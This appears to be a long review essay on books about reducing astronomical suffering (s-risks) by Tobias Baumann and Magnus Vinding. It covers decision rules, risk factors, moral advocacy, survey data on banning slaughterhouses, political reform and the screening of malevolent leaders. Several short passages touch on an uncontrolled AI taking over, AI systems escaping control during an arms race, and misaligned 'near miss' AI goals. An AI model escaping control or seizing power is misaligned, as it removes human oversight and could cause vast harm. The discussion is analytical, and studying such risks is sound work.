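One simple way to illustrate the effect of caution is to square the probability of doing at least as well as any given outcome. The chance of reaching the happy future, one in 100,000, then counts as only one in ten billion. The chance of avoiding the miserable future falls from 0.9999999 to about 0.9999998, which roughly doubles the weight given to that future.

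| Future | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −2 × 10¹² |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one by a hundred to one in the third column, but in the last column the miserable future outweighs it by two thousand to one. The mediocre future adds only about 10¹¹, too little to reverse this. Pettigrew argues that a cautious person with these values may therefore have to hasten human extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the values, but he is agnostic himself.

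Pettigrew's model compares doing nothing with two charities, one that makes extinction less likely and one that makes it more likely. Baumann's approach suggests a third, which would make a miserable future less likely without changing the risk of extinction. In the model's example, the charity that prevents extinction removes a thousandth of the extinction risk and gains about 10⁹ units of expected value. The third charity would gain about the same if it removed a thousandth of the risk of a miserable future and made a mediocre one more likely instead. Under the cautious rule, the third charity would gain twice as much, while the charity that prevents extinction would do slight harm.

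This argument helps Baumann because it could persuade people who reject suffering-focused ethics but dislike risking terrible outcomes. It doesn't answer Rozas, however, because this kind of caution gives unlikely catastrophes more weight and so makes fanaticism about s-risks worse.

### Is dystopia easier to prevent than utopia is to create?

Vinding's last reason for giving priority to s-risks is practical. Few people have worked on them, so he expects plenty of easy gains, especially from research into what would help. He also thinks that avoiding dystopias achieves more for the same effort than creating utopias, because bad states are easier to bring about than good ones. This idea is sometimes called the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. Vinding quotes Althaus and Gloor, who compare creating a vast and happy future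 without much suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and suggest that steering away from broad classes of terrible outcomes might be easier.

Baumann qualifies the argument from neglect in two ways. First, we have to count future work as well as current work, so a problem that everyone will eventually want to solve is less neglected than it looks. Outcomes that would be bad only for animals or artificial minds may stay neglected for longer, because few people care enough about those beings. Second, he allows in the interview that others may have ignored s-risks for good reasons, such as a belief that nobody can do anything about them.

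The argument from ease has a deeper problem. If there are many more ways for things to go badly than well, bad outcomes are easy to cause, but it doesn't follow that they are easy to prevent. Having many separate routes to an s-risk raises the total risk, and closing one route leaves the others open. With ten independent routes that each have a 2 percent chance, closing one lowers the total risk only from about 18 to 17 percent. Vinding's argument works better for measures that would reduce many of these risks at once.

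The 2021 reviewer of Vinding's book also doubted whether any government or influential person is really trying to create a utopia. Most charities try to relieve suffering, so the reviewer thought Vinding might be arguing against nobody. The reviewer withdrew this objection in December 2021, after becoming partly convinced that effective altruist organisations are a significant group with utopian aims, with funds and influence comparable to those of a small country such as Uruguay.

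The reviewer also asked why we are not already living in a dystopia if it is so much easier to end up in one. The reviewer pointed to modern medicine, greater leisure and the spread of knowledge, and originally took it as a fact that society was getting better. In the revised review, the reviewer calls this too bold and wonders whether the question has an objective answer, since people are big compared with atoms and small compared with galaxies.

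The retreat went further than it needed to. Human progress is evidence against the idea that societies drift into disaster at random, because people notice when their lives get worse and try to do something about it. But this response protects only those who can complain or fight back. The tens of billions of animals farmed each year cannot, and artificial minds might not be able to either.

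## How can people act now against futures they cannot foresee?

Artificial minds that could not complain would depend on protections that other people set up, perhaps long in advance. But nobody knows what such minds would be like or what would threaten them. If most s-risks are still unknown, as Baumann suspects, someone might spend a career on one scenario that never happens. In *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann therefore looks for conditions that would make many different s-risks more likely or more severe.

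Baumann took the idea of risk factors from disaster prevention. A disorganised government doesn't cause earthquakes, but more people die in an earthquake if the government is slow to send help. Similarly, smoking makes lung cancer, heart attacks and strokes more likely, so a doctor can advise a patient to stop without knowing which of these the patient would otherwise have had. Doctors learned about smoking by following large numbers of smokers, but nobody has observed an s-risk, so Baumann has to infer his factors from smaller disasters and from reasoning about how larger ones might happen.

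### Baumann's four factors

The most basic factor is powerful technology, because people can't cause astronomical suffering without it. Spacecraft that could reach other stars would let settlers take animal farming to thousands of planets. Cheap computing could let companies run vast numbers of artificial workers that suffer. Halting technological progress would remove most of the danger, but Rozas reports that Baumann thinks nobody can realistically do that. Technology also gives people ways to reduce suffering, such as anaesthetics and cultured meat.

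Too little effort at prevention also makes the worst futures more likely. If nobody studies which machines can feel, companies could run suffering minds for generations without knowing it. Rival settlers in space may go to war if governments don't agree on rules before settlement begins. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) describes space as a "free-for-all" at present.

Weak security and law enforcement would help people who want to do harm. A sadist with the right equipment could create minds to torture if no police force could find or stop him. Weak enforcement could also lead to suffering that nobody intends. A country might pass good laws to protect artificial workers, but companies could ignore those laws if nobody inspected the computers the workers run on.

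Polarisation and very different values make compromise harder. Two hostile blocs might end up in a war in which each threatens to torture beings the other cares about. Even in peacetime, they might fail to agree to ban a cruel but profitable practice, and each would continue it for fear of falling behind.

Other conditions could belong on the list. For example, genetic engineering might produce animals that survive and breed no matter how miserable they are, which would make suffering worse on farms and on any planet where people released them.

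### Why combinations may be worse than their sum

Each of these conditions may do limited damage alone. A sadist without advanced technology can hurt only those within reach, and a society with that technology may use it kindly if its laws work and its citizens trust one another. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay that draws on Baumann and Vinding, suggests that risk factors compound, so the worst s-risks are most likely where several occur together. Similarly, smoking and asbestos exposure together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects.

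Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1 in 10,000 when none of the four factors is present and 3 in 10,000 when any one of them is. The table compares the effect of further factors if they add to the risk and if they multiply it.

| Factors present | Chance in 10,000 if each adds 2 | Chance in 10,000 if each triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 5 | 9 |
| Three | 7 | 27 |
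| Four | 9 | 81 |

If each factor multiplies the chance, removing one from a world with all four lowers it by 54 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 for removing the only factor in a safer world.

The essay concludes that keeping many factors at fairly safe levels is better than trying to eliminate any one of them. Compounding alone does not support this. In the world with all four factors, suppose people can reduce the multipliers by two points in total. Taking both points off one factor lowers the chance to 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in 10,000, while taking one point off each of two factors lowers it only to 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 in 10,000.

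Spreading the effort is better if the first improvements are much cheaper than the last ones. Suppose the first point off any factor costs $1 million and the second costs $3 million. With $4 million, people could eliminate one factor and reach 27, or take one point off all four and reach 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Costs probably rise this way for crime and polarisation, which governments can reduce but not abolish.

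### The bounding approach

In chapter 9 of *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding presents a similar strategy, which he calls the bounding approach. He pictures society in a landscape with many dimensions, one for each kind of worst-case risk. The aim is to build a wall that keeps us far from the regions where events could spiral out of control. No single policy or generation could build such a wall, so each generation would have to strengthen what it inherited.

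The approach is meant for people who know little about the dangers. The captain of a ship off an uncharted coast can't say where the rocks are, but can avoid most of them by staying well out to sea. Vinding thinks policies can likewise be "wiser than our state of knowledge", because they can protect us from dangers whose details we don't know. He warns against concentrating on one vivid risk, and suggests that we might try to avoid the worst 15 percent of outcomes instead of the worst 0.1 percent.

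Nobody can measure how close an s-risk is, so Vinding proposes proxies, measures that are easier to estimate than future suffering and tend to correlate with it. He wants to increase three of them: cooperation, concern for the suffering of all sentient beings, and the knowledge and resources people need to reduce suffering. As a first approximation, he would judge policies by their combined score on such measures. A bitter campaign that won better conditions for some animals this year might score badly, because it could turn the public against their cause for much longer.

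Choices are hard when reducing one danger increases another. A world government with strong police powers could suppress war and extortion, but it might help a future tyrant stay in power forever, and Baumann considers a permanent totalitarian regime a plausible s-risk. Vinding's proxies can help people notice such a conflict, but he gives no weights for resolving it. He calls the framework preliminary and hopes others will find better proxies.

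### Preparing the people who come later

People who live closer to future dangers may be able to foresee them even if we can't. Baumann thinks the most important thing to do now may be "capacity building", which means putting compassionate people of the future in a better position to reduce suffering. DiGiovanni presents it as one of two ways to cope with uncertainty about distant effects. The other is to work on factors in the near future.

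This work includes researching how s-risks could arise and what would prevent them, and building a community of people who know and care about the subject. Baumann wants the movement to be stable as well as large, with well-developed ideas, useful contacts and healthy social norms.

Such a community may find it hard to stay motivated. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* points out that the goal is abstract and never complete, and that people who pursue it well may have nothing to show for it. The essay recommends nearer goals, such as learning skills and building knowledge, and advises people to look after their sleep and health. It also warns against mistaking a proxy for the real goal. For example, a movement that judged itself by its membership could grow for decades without making any s-risk less likely.

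Vinding adds that capacity is not always good, because some knowledge and technology will probably increase suffering, especially in the wrong hands. He wants people to speed up work in fields such as social science and practical ethics while holding back whatever is likely to cause enormous harm.

One danger of capacity building is that every generation could leave action to the next, because the next will always know more. Baumann says whether we can safely leave moral advocacy to our successors depends partly on whether values will become locked in soon.

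Donors face a similar choice between paying for such work now and investing the money for later. The usual argument for waiting is that most people are impatient and will pay interest to have money sooner, so a patient altruist can profit. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, doubts this because safe investments paid little interest at the time. To earn more, a donor has to buy riskier assets such as shares.

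Over a century, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 at an annual return of 5 percent after inflation, but to only $2,700 at 1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that the fund collapses or its managers abandon the donor's aims, it has only about a 13 percent chance of lasting the century, and the expected sums fall to about $17,400 and $360. At the lower rate, waiting then makes sense only if a dollar will do almost three times as much good in a hundred years as it does now. Baumann mentions that the best opportunities may instead become scarcer over time.

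### Why try to change people's values?

In Baumann's view, the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future will go. According to Rozas, the book pays more attention to moral advocacy than to building a movement or improving political institutions.

Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, gives the main reason, which is that advocacy doesn't depend on detailed forecasts. People who care about suffering can respond to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But he acknowledges three assumptions:

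- Advocacy increases the number of people who hold the values, instead of provoking an equally strong reaction.
- Better values lead to better actions. A possible counterexample is that many animal rights advocates want to preserve wilderness, although wild animals suffer there.
- Human values will still influence the future, which might not be true if an uncontrolled AI took over.

He hopes that even a little concern will greatly reduce suffering. Most people care little about farmed animals, but societies have still passed basic welfare laws and introduced stunning before slaughter, which prevents much of the pain at low cost. A modest concern for artificial minds might likewise be enough to prevent the suffering that is easiest to avoid. For this to work, people have to apply their concern consistently, unlike those who love dogs but ignore pigs.

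Some historians of technology might reply that values follow material conditions. They might say that slavery ended because industrial machines made it unnecessary, not because abolitionists changed people's minds. Baumann answers that values also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up work on cultured meat. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that when one group spreads its values, others respond by spreading opposing ones, so nothing changes overall. Baumann thinks this rarely applies to compassion, because hardly anyone wants the exact opposite. He is mildly optimistic about advocacy, though he suspects that shaping new technology could achieve more if people knew how.

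### Caring about more beings, or more about suffering

Moral circle expansion means extending moral concern to beings now left out, such as animals and possible artificial minds. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez argue for prioritizing it because a lack of moral consideration could harm an astronomical number of future beings.

Vinding argues that animals deserve moral concern because only the capacity to feel determines whether a being's suffering matters. People cite abilities such as language or planning for the future to justify giving animals less weight, but some humans lack each of these abilities, and we don't think their suffering matters less. His criterion would also include artificial minds that can feel, even if they have no face or voice to arouse our sympathy.

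Baumann thinks people may find it easier to accept concern for future minds than for today's animals, because it doesn't require them to give up meat. But living animals are easier to relate to, so he recommends talking about animals while stressing arguments that apply to all sentient beings. He says it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best campaigns for today's animals were also the best way to reduce s-risks.

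Advocates can also promote concern for suffering itself. Baumann suggests this partly as a safeguard against the possible downsides of a wider moral circle. The table shows why someone might want to promote both, using the example of a society that could create artificial minds capable of suffering.

| Whom people care about | No special priority for suffering | Priority for reducing suffering |
|---|---|---|
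| Humans only | They may use suffering minds as tools | They may still use suffering minds as tools |
| All sentient beings | They try to treat artificial minds well, but may create vast numbers because most will be happy | They try to treat artificial minds well, and hesitate to create more if some will suffer |

### Could a wider moral circle backfire?

The lower middle cell of the table gives one way a wider moral circle could do harm. Unlike people who don't care about artificial minds, those who do may feel morally obliged to fill a galaxy with as many as possible if they expect most of them to live happily. They could then bring about the future in Vinding's example, with its 10²⁴ tormented lives.

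A wider moral circle could also lead to conflict. Activists might demand rights for artificial minds, and companies or governments might refuse to grant them. Baumann names severe conflict involving altruistic movements as a possible source of s-risks. Concern for artificial minds also makes people easier to blackmail, because a threat to torture those minds works only on someone who cares about them.

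Finally, clumsy advocacy could make people's values worse. Vinding thinks values have more room to get worse than to get better, and warns that pushing a few people towards cruelty or revenge could undo the good of making many others a little kinder.

Baumann warns that moral circle expansion could backfire. Rozas finds this controversial, because the cases where expansion would do harm seem much less plausible than those where it would do a great deal of good. History gives this view some support. Factory farming shows what can happen to beings outside the circle, and it is hard to name a disaster of similar size that people caused by caring about too many beings.

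But anyone who goes by expected value also has to compare the sizes of the harms and benefits. Suppose a campaign has a 50 percent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000. On average it prevents 5 units and causes 10, even though success is fifty times as likely as disaster. Rozas therefore also needs to assume that the possible harms are not vastly greater than the benefits. That may well be true, since indifference to artificial minds could also lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

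Rozas and Baumann may disagree less than this exchange suggests. When a reader of *How can we reduce s-risks?* asked about the risk of backfiring in 2021, Baumann replied that he was "fairly optimistic" about thoughtful forms of moral circle expansion. He held this view weakly, partly because other researchers were less hopeful, and he was much less sure about funding the animal rights group PETA. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* tentatively suggests that changing attitudes could achieve more than changing behaviour, but with a slightly greater risk of backfiring.

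### Do almost half of Americans want to ban slaughterhouses?

In his 2020 book, Vinding advises advocates to try to change laws and institutions instead of asking individuals to change their diets. He cites a 2017 survey in which almost half of Americans favoured banning factory farming and slaughterhouses. He sees enormous potential in this approach because a narrow majority can change the law in a democracy.

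*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) covered 1,094 adults. Of those who gave an opinion, 48.9 percent supported a ban on factory farming and 47.4 percent a ban on slaughterhouses. But 97.5 percent also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, even though a ban on slaughterhouses would take most of that choice away.

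The Sentience Institute has repeated its survey five times, most recently in 2025 (Anthis and Ladak, 2026, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*). Early repeats gave similar results on slaughterhouses, so the answers were not a fluke. But asking the same question again can't show whether people have thought about what a ban would mean.

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes two surveys from 2022 that tested this. The think tank's researchers explained that slaughterhouses are where farmed animals are killed for meat, and gave one argument for banning them and one against. They also asked some people to explain their answers. The table compares the results with those of the 2017 survey and of a 2018 study by Norwood and Murray, who asked supporters of a ban whether they had known that they could not eat meat without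 slaughterhouses.

| Survey | How researchers asked | Support for banning slaughterhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | No explanation | 43 percent, counting people with no opinion |
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | No explanation, then leaving out supporters who said they had not known | 34 percent |
| Rethink Priorities, first survey | Explanation and arguments | 20 percent |
| Rethink Priorities, first survey | The same, and people had to explain their answers | 8 percent |
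| Rethink Priorities, second survey | The same, and people had to explain their answers | 16 percent |

The last of the three figures from 2022 is the most reliable, because it comes from 2,698 people, compared with 350 in each half of the first survey. Some of the fall may be due to the claim, in the argument against a ban, that existing practices were humane. But meat producers would make much the same claim in a real campaign, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how people would vote.

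These later surveys do not measure support for a ban on factory farming, which would still allow meat from other farms. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports that 45 percent of Americans support such a ban and 30 percent oppose it, but that only 1 percent of people name factory farming among their country's three most important issues. Because so few people consider the issue a priority, support for a ban might not last through a campaign.

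Vinding also mentioned a Swiss campaign that had collected enough signatures for a national vote on banning factory farming. In the 2022 vote, 37 percent were in favour, according to a comment on *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. That year, 48 percent of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. The Sioux Falls result is weak evidence of concern for animals, because the group behind the proposal did not object to slaughterhouses elsewhere.

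More modest proposals do better. *How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals* tested eight policies, and only one, strengthening regulations so that fewer animals live on factory farms, made candidates more popular than proposing no change. Candidates who proposed it could expect 61 percent of the vote in a two-person race. Vinding may therefore be right that people will accept changes to institutions, but the evidence favours asking for stricter rules before asking for a ban.

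## What do the books ask of politics and of technology?

In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding asks politicians and voters to separate questions about values from questions about which policies work. Under his "two-step ideal", they first state their values and defend them with arguments, then treat the choice of policy as an open question and look to evidence to answer it. People who argue about banning slaughterhouses, for example, often argue at the same time about whether animals' suffering matters enough to justify a ban and whether a ban would work.

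Suppose two legislators oppose a tax on meat, one because he thinks the suffering of pigs doesn't matter and the other because she thinks farmers would move abroad. A moral argument might persuade the first, but only trade figures will persuade the second. Vinding also thinks that people who have settled their values have more reason to get the facts right, because a policy based on false beliefs will fail by their own standards. He admits that this way of thinking doesn't come naturally, but points out that reading and democracy don't either. He would like schools to teach ethics alongside history and physics, and he expects progress to be slow.

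*Book review reasoned politics* (2023), a blog post, proposes reversing Vinding's order and considering facts before values, because facts provoke less emotion than questions about one's own morals. Vinding kept his order but suggested adding a "step 0" in which people learn about common biases. One advantage of starting with values is that we need them to decide which facts to collect. A study of farm subsidies that measures only farmers' incomes is useless to someone who cares about hens. But people who have publicly committed themselves to a value may find it hard to reconsider once they learn what they would have to give up for it. In practice they will have to go back and forth between values and facts, which Vinding's ideal allows, since he considers neither step ever finished.

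### Does a focus on suffering override other political values?

For his own first step, Vinding proposes a strong "prima facie" duty to reduce suffering, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. This is weaker than his earlier principle that preventing extreme suffering comes before everything else, and someone who believes in inviolable rights can accept it. He also shows that the idea has a long history in political thought. Karl Popper wanted governments to minimise avoidable suffering and leave happiness mostly to private initiative, because he feared a state trying to maximise happiness would become a benevolent dictatorship. Judith Shklar, who defended liberal democracy, thought its first task was to prevent cruelty.

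Vinding argues that even people who care only about suffering should usually respect other political values. He compares individual rights to anaesthetics, because both are inventions that have prevented a great deal of suffering. He also cites experiments by Everett and colleagues, in which people were less willing to trust and cooperate with someone who decided each case by calculating the consequences. A party that broke its promises whenever it calculated that breaking them would do more good would soon have no allies. And a policy that seems good in theory can do harm if it makes voters hate the people who proposed it.

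This is convincing for freedom of speech or protection from violence, but less so for rights whose exercise harms others. Vinding mentions Clark Wolf's view that some property rights may be overridden if exercising them would cause significant suffering to future generations. Vinding himself wants society to outlaw industrial practices that cause animals intense suffering for the sake of taste or fashion. Most people eat meat produced this way, and many would regard the ban as a serious restriction on their freedom.

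### From a moral premise to farm subsidies

Vinding's case against subsidies for animal farming and fishing shows how the two steps work together. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

1. Equal suffering matters equally, whatever species the sufferer belongs to.
2. Farming and fishing cause enormous suffering. Besides the tens of billions of land animals on farms, people catch more than a trillion wild fish a year, many of which take over an hour to suffocate or freeze to death.
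3. Governments make animal products cheaper. Vinding reports that livestock subsidies take up about 20 percent of the European Union's budget, or roughly €30 billion a year, and that governments worldwide spend about $35 billion a year on fishing subsidies.
4. People buy more of a food when it is cheaper.
5. So governments should end these subsidies and, if they subsidise food at all, support plant-based or new foods that do less harm.

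The first step is the moral premise, and the next three are claims about the world. Vinding also distinguishes between what a whole society strongly motivated to reduce suffering should do and what the few people who already have that motivation can achieve now. Such a society would abolish factory farming, while those few people can ask for an end to subsidies, which might also appeal to taxpayers and doctors. Vinding therefore adds that eating more animal products raises the risk of heart disease and cancer, and that several pandemics began with farmed or hunted animals. One of his examples, AIDS, doesn't support ending subsidies, because people caught the virus by hunting wild apes.

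The recommendation's effect on suffering depends on what people would buy instead. If beef became more expensive, some people would switch to chicken. It takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so a reform that raised only the price of beef could increase the number of animals on factory farms. Fishing subsidies keep boats at sea even where few fish are left, so ending them might let stocks recover and allow fleets to catch more fish in later years. Vinding calls his policy proposals tentative, and that caution is warranted here because a reformer would need figures for each species to know whether suffering would fall.

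Some of his other proposals are easier to defend. Several countries already ban common factory-farming practices but rarely prosecute anyone for them, so campaigners can demand enforcement. Vinding also wants more public money for rescuing and vaccinating wild animals. Denmark's animal ambulance service, which relies mostly on private funds, receives over 70,000 calls a year and sends out an ambulance more than 8,000 times. He notes that people resist the abstract idea of intervening in nature much more than treating an injured animal or vaccinating wildlife against rabies.

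The later policy chapters cover liberty, equality, justice and democracy. Vinding ends the book with a manifesto for an imaginary party, the Alliance of Reason and Compassion.

### Would parliamentary government make the future safer?

Baumann devotes chapter 9 of *Avoiding the Worst* to better politics. According to Rozas, Baumann thinks better institutions could make s-risks less likely by reducing conflict and instability, though he expects them to be hard to achieve. One of his suggestions is to gradually replace presidential systems with parliamentary ones.

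Baumann had already suggested political reforms in a 2020 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, including institutions to represent future generations, prediction markets (where people bet on future events, so that prices indicate how likely those events are) and measures against excessive polarisation. He warned against concentrating on visible reforms such as a new voting system, because unwritten norms matter just as much. For example, most people accept that physically attacking political opponents is wrong, but no similar norm requires politicians to check their facts.

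The argument for parliamentary government starts from how presidential and parliamentary systems handle deadlock. In a presidential system, voters elect the president separately from the legislature and for a fixed term. If the two deadlock, usually neither can remove the other before the next election, and one side may be tempted to break the rules or call in the army. In a parliamentary system, the legislature can dismiss the prime minister and choose another.

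In 1993 the political scientists Alfred Stepan and Cindy Skach compared how well the two systems lasted in 53 countries that had been democratic for at least one year between 1973 and 1989. None of these countries belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| System | Countries | Democratic for ten years in a row | Had a military coup while democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 28 | 17 (61 percent) | 5 (18 percent) |
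| Presidential | 25 | 5 (20 percent) | 10 (40 percent) |

In a summary of their study, GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, also lists as an advantage of parliamentary government that it is easier to remove a leader who rules at the edge of the constitution.

These are large differences, but the countries also differed in other ways. Many of the presidential democracies were in Latin America, where armies had often seized power before, while many of the parliamentary ones were former British colonies with no such history. An army used to ruling might overthrow a prime minister as readily as a president. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the difference the constitutions explain.

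More recently, Casal Bértoa and a co-author argue that electing a president by popular vote quickly unsettles a party system. Parties then need one set of alliances to win the presidency and another to govern in the legislature, which makes it harder to predict which parties will work together.

But parliamentary systems also vary. *Party-system polarisation, legislative institutions and cabinet survival in 28 parliamentary democracies, 1945–2019* (Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld, 2022) examines whether particular rules help governments survive when parties are far apart. These rules include the majority needed to bring down a government and the prime minister's power to dissolve parliament. The study compares only parliamentary democracies, so it cannot show whether a presidential country would gain by switching.

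How widely a system shares power may also matter more than whether it has a president. In *Professor Arend Lijphart*, an interview from the European Center for Populism Studies, the political scientist says that power has become concentrated in the American presidency, but that the same can happen in a parliamentary system such as Britain's. Steffen Ganghof favours what he calls semi-parliamentary government, with Australia as an example. Tsebelis (2023) explains in *Comments on semi-parliamentarism* that this keeps a separation of powers like a presidential system's without making one person the centre of the executive.

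Countries rarely make such changes. In a thesis on the subject, Sun lists only six democracies that changed their form of government between 1945 and 2024: France, Papua New Guinea, Israel, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Senegal. In his essay, Baumann gives the related example of Britain, which still elects its House of Commons by first-past-the-post although campaigns for voting reform go back centuries.

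Stepan and Skach's figures show that parliamentary democracies outside the rich world lasted longer. To connect this to s-risks, Baumann also needs to assume that the same would hold in the countries that will control the most powerful technology, that longer-lasting democracies would prevent the worst conflicts, and that this would make astronomical suffering less likely. Nobody has tested the last assumption, and Baumann raises doubts about it in his footnotes. He says totalitarian rule is not necessarily a large s-risk, because the main danger may come from extremist ideologies. He also says a government can be effective by its citizens' standards and still neglect the suffering of other beings. Denmark, for example, is a stable parliamentary democracy with one of the world's most intensive pig industries.

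Baumann concludes in the essay that political reform deserves top priority only if someone can identify proposals that are achievable and reliably beneficial. Replacing presidents with prime ministers doesn't yet meet that standard.

### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Good institutions matter partly because of who may end up running them. Vinding considers it "of utmost importance" to keep people who want others to suffer from gaining influence. Two years before his book, Baumann developed this concern with David Althaus in the essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They point out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators played a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

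The books are concerned with what psychologists call the "dark tetrad": narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain). People with these traits often rise to power, and they are more likely than others to do great harm once they have it. They may start wars, spread extreme ideologies or undermine public institutions. With advanced technology, they could also cause an s-risk.

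Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop cheat-proof measures of malevolence for screening candidates for powerful positions. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises their proposals for new technology. AI developers could make malevolent traits less common in the environments where they train their systems. If people ever learn to copy a human brain onto a computer, they could copy only volunteers who score low on malevolence.

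Screening has several practical problems. A clever manipulator can give kind answers on a questionnaire, and a test that nobody could cheat might require years of research. Even a good test would exclude many harmless people if malevolence is rare. Suppose 10,000 people seek high office and 100 of them are malevolent. A test that detects 90 percent of malevolent people, but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, gives these results:

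- malevolent people flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- harmless people flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

About 85 percent of the people the test excludes are harmless, and the ten malevolent people who pass can now campaign as officially safe. The test does better if malevolent people are more likely to seek power. If 1,000 of the candidates are malevolent, a third of those excluded are harmless. But a general who seizes power in a coup will not take the test, so screening is weakest against some of the people its supporters fear most.

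The civil liberties objections are at least as serious. Compulsory screening would punish people for a trait before they had done anything wrong and would take part of the choice of leaders away from voters. If the test used brain scans, it would also invade candidates' mental privacy. Whoever controlled the test would have great power, so a malevolent leader would have a strong reason to take it over. Psychiatric diagnosis has been abused for political ends before, when Soviet psychiatrists declared dissidents mentally ill and had them locked up in hospitals.

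A milder version would let candidates take the test voluntarily and publish the result, leaving the decision to voters. Companies could also test employees who have access to their most dangerous systems, much as governments already vet people who handle secrets. Term limits, independent courts and a free press don't require anyone to identify malevolent leaders, because they restrain every leader. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, rates work in this area "sometimes recommended". Its staff think such work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but they know of fewer good opportunities in it than in their top priorities.

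### Can moral concern keep pace with technology?

In his chapter on emerging technologies, Baumann assumes that nobody can realistically halt technological progress. His 2021 essay on reducing s-risks left attempts to do so off its list of promising measures, partly because they would probably provoke a backlash. As Rozas explains, Baumann worries that technology may develop faster than ethical concern. If people cannot slow the technology, they have to do the moral and safety work faster.

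This premise is more plausible for technology as a whole than for each technology. Most countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, for example, and although some have cheated, none openly sells them. Vinding wants to outlaw the creation of new kinds of suffering beings. He cites Thomas Metzinger, who recommends a ban on all research that "risks or directly aims at" creating artificial conscious experience. Vinding thinks a ban could be easier than ending animal farming or helping wild animals on a large scale, because the problem is not yet extensive. He would begin by talking to scientists and ethicists, since a public campaign could easily look alarmist.

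The difficulty is the word "risks". A law against deliberately creating minds that suffer would be fairly easy to write, but it would miss companies that created such minds by accident, which is what Baumann's incidental s-risks are about. A law against any research that might create them could cover much of the AI industry, because nobody yet knows which systems can feel. The industry would fight such a law, and its resistance will grow as more of the economy depends on those systems.

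Baumann also wants people to introduce new technology without destabilising politics, because instability could start an arms race or help malevolent people get dangerous tools. Suppose two rival countries are building powerful AI. Both would be safer if each spent a year checking whether its systems could suffer or escape control, but each fears that the other will use the year to get ahead. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and if one country might win the race permanently, the other may have no later chance to retaliate. They would therefore need inspections or some other way to verify that both were waiting.

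Rozas reports that the book presents AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, as one of the best ways to prevent s-risks from technology. But not all safety work reduces s-risks equally, since a system that keeps humans alive may still run suffering subroutines. DiGiovanni therefore lists more specific tasks, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, improving security inside AI companies, and helping those companies coordinate.

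Another of those tasks is to prevent "near misses", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values but get some detail badly wrong. An AI that has only a trivial goal may have little reason to create beings that can feel. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with living minds could create an enormous number of miserable ones if it misunderstands what is good for them. Safety work that brings developers closer to success might therefore make near misses more likely.

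Suppose a successful AI leads to 1 unit of suffering, one with a trivial goal to 10 units, and a near miss to 1,000. A research programme reduces the chance of the trivial goal by ten percentage points. If nine of those points go to success and one goes to a near miss, the change in expected suffering is:

- trivial goal: −0.10 × 10 = −1
- success: +0.09 × 1 = +0.09
- near miss: +0.01 × 1,000 = +10

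The programme then adds about 9 units of suffering. With these invented figures, it reduces suffering only if less than about 1/110 of the shifted probability goes to near misses. Someone who cares mainly about survival could support the programme in either case, but someone who wants to prevent s-risks first needs to know how likely a near miss is.

It is uncertain how much time remains for any of this. In his essay on political reform, Baumann suggested aiming for a society that works well in 2100, though he conceded in a footnote that one could focus on AI instead if it might soon transform the world. By late 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research. This progress makes the footnote much more important than it was in 2020 and favours work that could have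 an effect within a few years, such as agreements between AI companies, over constitutional reforms that might take generations.

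## Who read and reviewed the books, and what did they conclude?

Much of the published praise for these books comes from people who had already made the reduction of suffering their priority. But agreements between AI companies and bans on cruel research need support from people who have never considered doing so.

### Endorsements

Vinding announced his 2020 book on an effective altruism forum in a post titled *New book*. The post included endorsements from Leighton and from three writers whose work the book draws on: Jamie Mayerfeld, David Pearce and Thomas Metzinger. Mayerfeld wrote that it "could be the most important book you will ever read" and singled out its account of the biases that lead people to neglect suffering. Metzinger praised Vinding's courage more than any particular argument. He called suffering a taboo subject that doesn't help an academic career, and recommended the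 book as an entry point.

Pearce also endorsed Baumann's book, as did Oscar Horta, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Animal Ethics, who called it "groundbreaking". These endorsements show that people who know the subject well thought the books represented it well, but they are weak evidence that the arguments succeed, because authors choose whom to ask and what to print.

Peter Singer praised Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, though his own views are further from Vinding's, since he has defended classical utilitarianism. The book is about habits and motivation, so a reader can admire it without accepting that reducing suffering takes priority.

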